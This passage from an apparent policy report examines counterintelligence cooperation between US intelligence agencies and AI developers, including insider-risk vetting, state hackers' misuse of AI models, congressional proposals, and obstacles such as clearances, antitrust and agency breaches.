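- Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director, sits on its national security advisory council.
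- Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

A former intelligence officer knows how a foreign service recruits engineers, which approaches tend to work and whom to call at the FBI, and can use that experience to design better vetting without revealing secrets. But officers must still protect classified information after they leave, and they normally lose access to new reports. An officer who left in 2023 can probably describe a service's habits well, since these change slowly, but may know nothing about its latest tools or whom it is recruiting now.

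Developers also have a source of intelligence that most operators lack, because state hackers use their products. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The company could read the hackers' instructions to the model and see which tasks they gave it and where it failed. Intelligence agencies would very much want such records, so developers have something to trade that a small water company doesn't.

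However, a developer can see only the hackers who use its own models. As good open-weight models spread, a careful state intelligence service can run one on its own computers, where no American company can monitor its use.

### Proposals for closer cooperation

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the agencies were doing too little for AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build the leading models. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought years of fighting terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), which reported the hearing, noted that recent executive orders had given the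 FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum computing research, but that AI had no equivalent counterintelligence framework.

In later testimony to the same committee, Feith offered the most detailed plan. He wanted permanent channels for classified threat intelligence, along with government help in vetting staff, investigating suspicions and responding to incidents. In exchange, laboratories would meet "serious standards" for controlling access, monitoring their systems and checking suppliers.

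This resembles the Solarium Commission's bargain, which Congress dropped after business groups objected. Such a bargain might be easier to agree on if it covered only a few AI developers, some of which want the intelligence. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for standing classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies and faster security clearances for industry staff.

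Feith also wanted the agencies to look beyond the best-known AI laboratories. A startup can become important in months, but the government may notice only when it wins a defense contract or suffers a break-in. He proposed giving companies that cross a "counterintelligence threshold" a designated contact, better threat intelligence and voluntary security assessments. They would take on heavier obligations only if they received classified information or sensitive contracts. He did not specify how agencies would recognize when a company had crossed the threshold. A list of such companies would help the agencies, but it could also help a foreign intelligence service choose targets.

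The November report from the two House committees also includes a section of recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. Part of the report is in a classified annex.

The government could also treat advanced AI as its own critical industry. That might open DHS's clearance program to more developers' employees, but pipeline companies with cleared staff still received little classified information. A joint center like the one for energy companies would probably be more useful to developers choosing long-term defenses.

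### Obstacles to sharing more

Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot hold a US clearance. A developer can still send a cleared security chief to a briefing, but the chief may be unable to explain any resulting restriction to the people it affects. If a briefing named one country and the company then limited access for researchers from there, those researchers would quickly guess the reason. The company could lose talented staff because of a report it can't discuss with them.

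On June 12, 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1. Developers that saw this may mistrust the government and hesitate to show officials where their security is weak, since the government could use those weaknesses as grounds for another order. Joint attack exercises would produce evidence of such weaknesses.

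NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system on which the military depends. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. If a developer quarrels with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, some of the developer's access to intelligence could therefore depend on such an exception.

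**Antitrust.** Developers could learn a lot from each other about fake applicants and suspicious accounts. But in September 2026 subscribers sued four developers, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The case is not about threat intelligence, but it probably makes lawyers more nervous about meetings between competitors. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 information-sharing act may not clearly cover information about a job applicant's false references. Agencies can avoid the problem by briefing each company separately, but then companies lose the chance to discover through discussion that they rejected the same applicant.

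CISA has the most experience helping private operators, but it had little influence on the White House's early work on advanced AI. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source who described CISA as "at the table, not in the game." Leaving intelligence agencies to share threat information puts developers in closer contact with the holders of the classified material. But those agencies are less used to writing for readers without security clearances, and a small developer with no former intelligence officers on its staff may not know whom to ask.

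The Post reports that the CIA briefs "leading" companies. If they learn what Chinese laboratories are working on and a smaller American competitor does not, the government has given the strongest firms an advantage over the rest. Limiting the group protects the sources, and the largest developers are probably the most likely targets for spies. These are better reasons for warning those developers about spies than for giving them intelligence on their competitors.

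**Breaches of the agencies.** In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other spy agencies discovered that hackers had broken into a system for open-source intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The hackers may have used an AI tool called Artex, and investigators suspected China but had not confirmed its involvement. Officials said the breach had exposed only unclassified data. In December the New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had also reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

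A developer in a partnership under NSPM-11 may hand over diagrams of its networks, results of test attacks and the names of employees it is worried about. Much of this would be unclassified, so agencies could keep it on the less protected kind of system that hackers entered in November. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it would have a good plan for stealing from the developer. The developer could reduce this risk by showing officials its most sensitive documents on its own premises and not letting them take anything away. Agencies usually impose the same conditions on the companies they brief.
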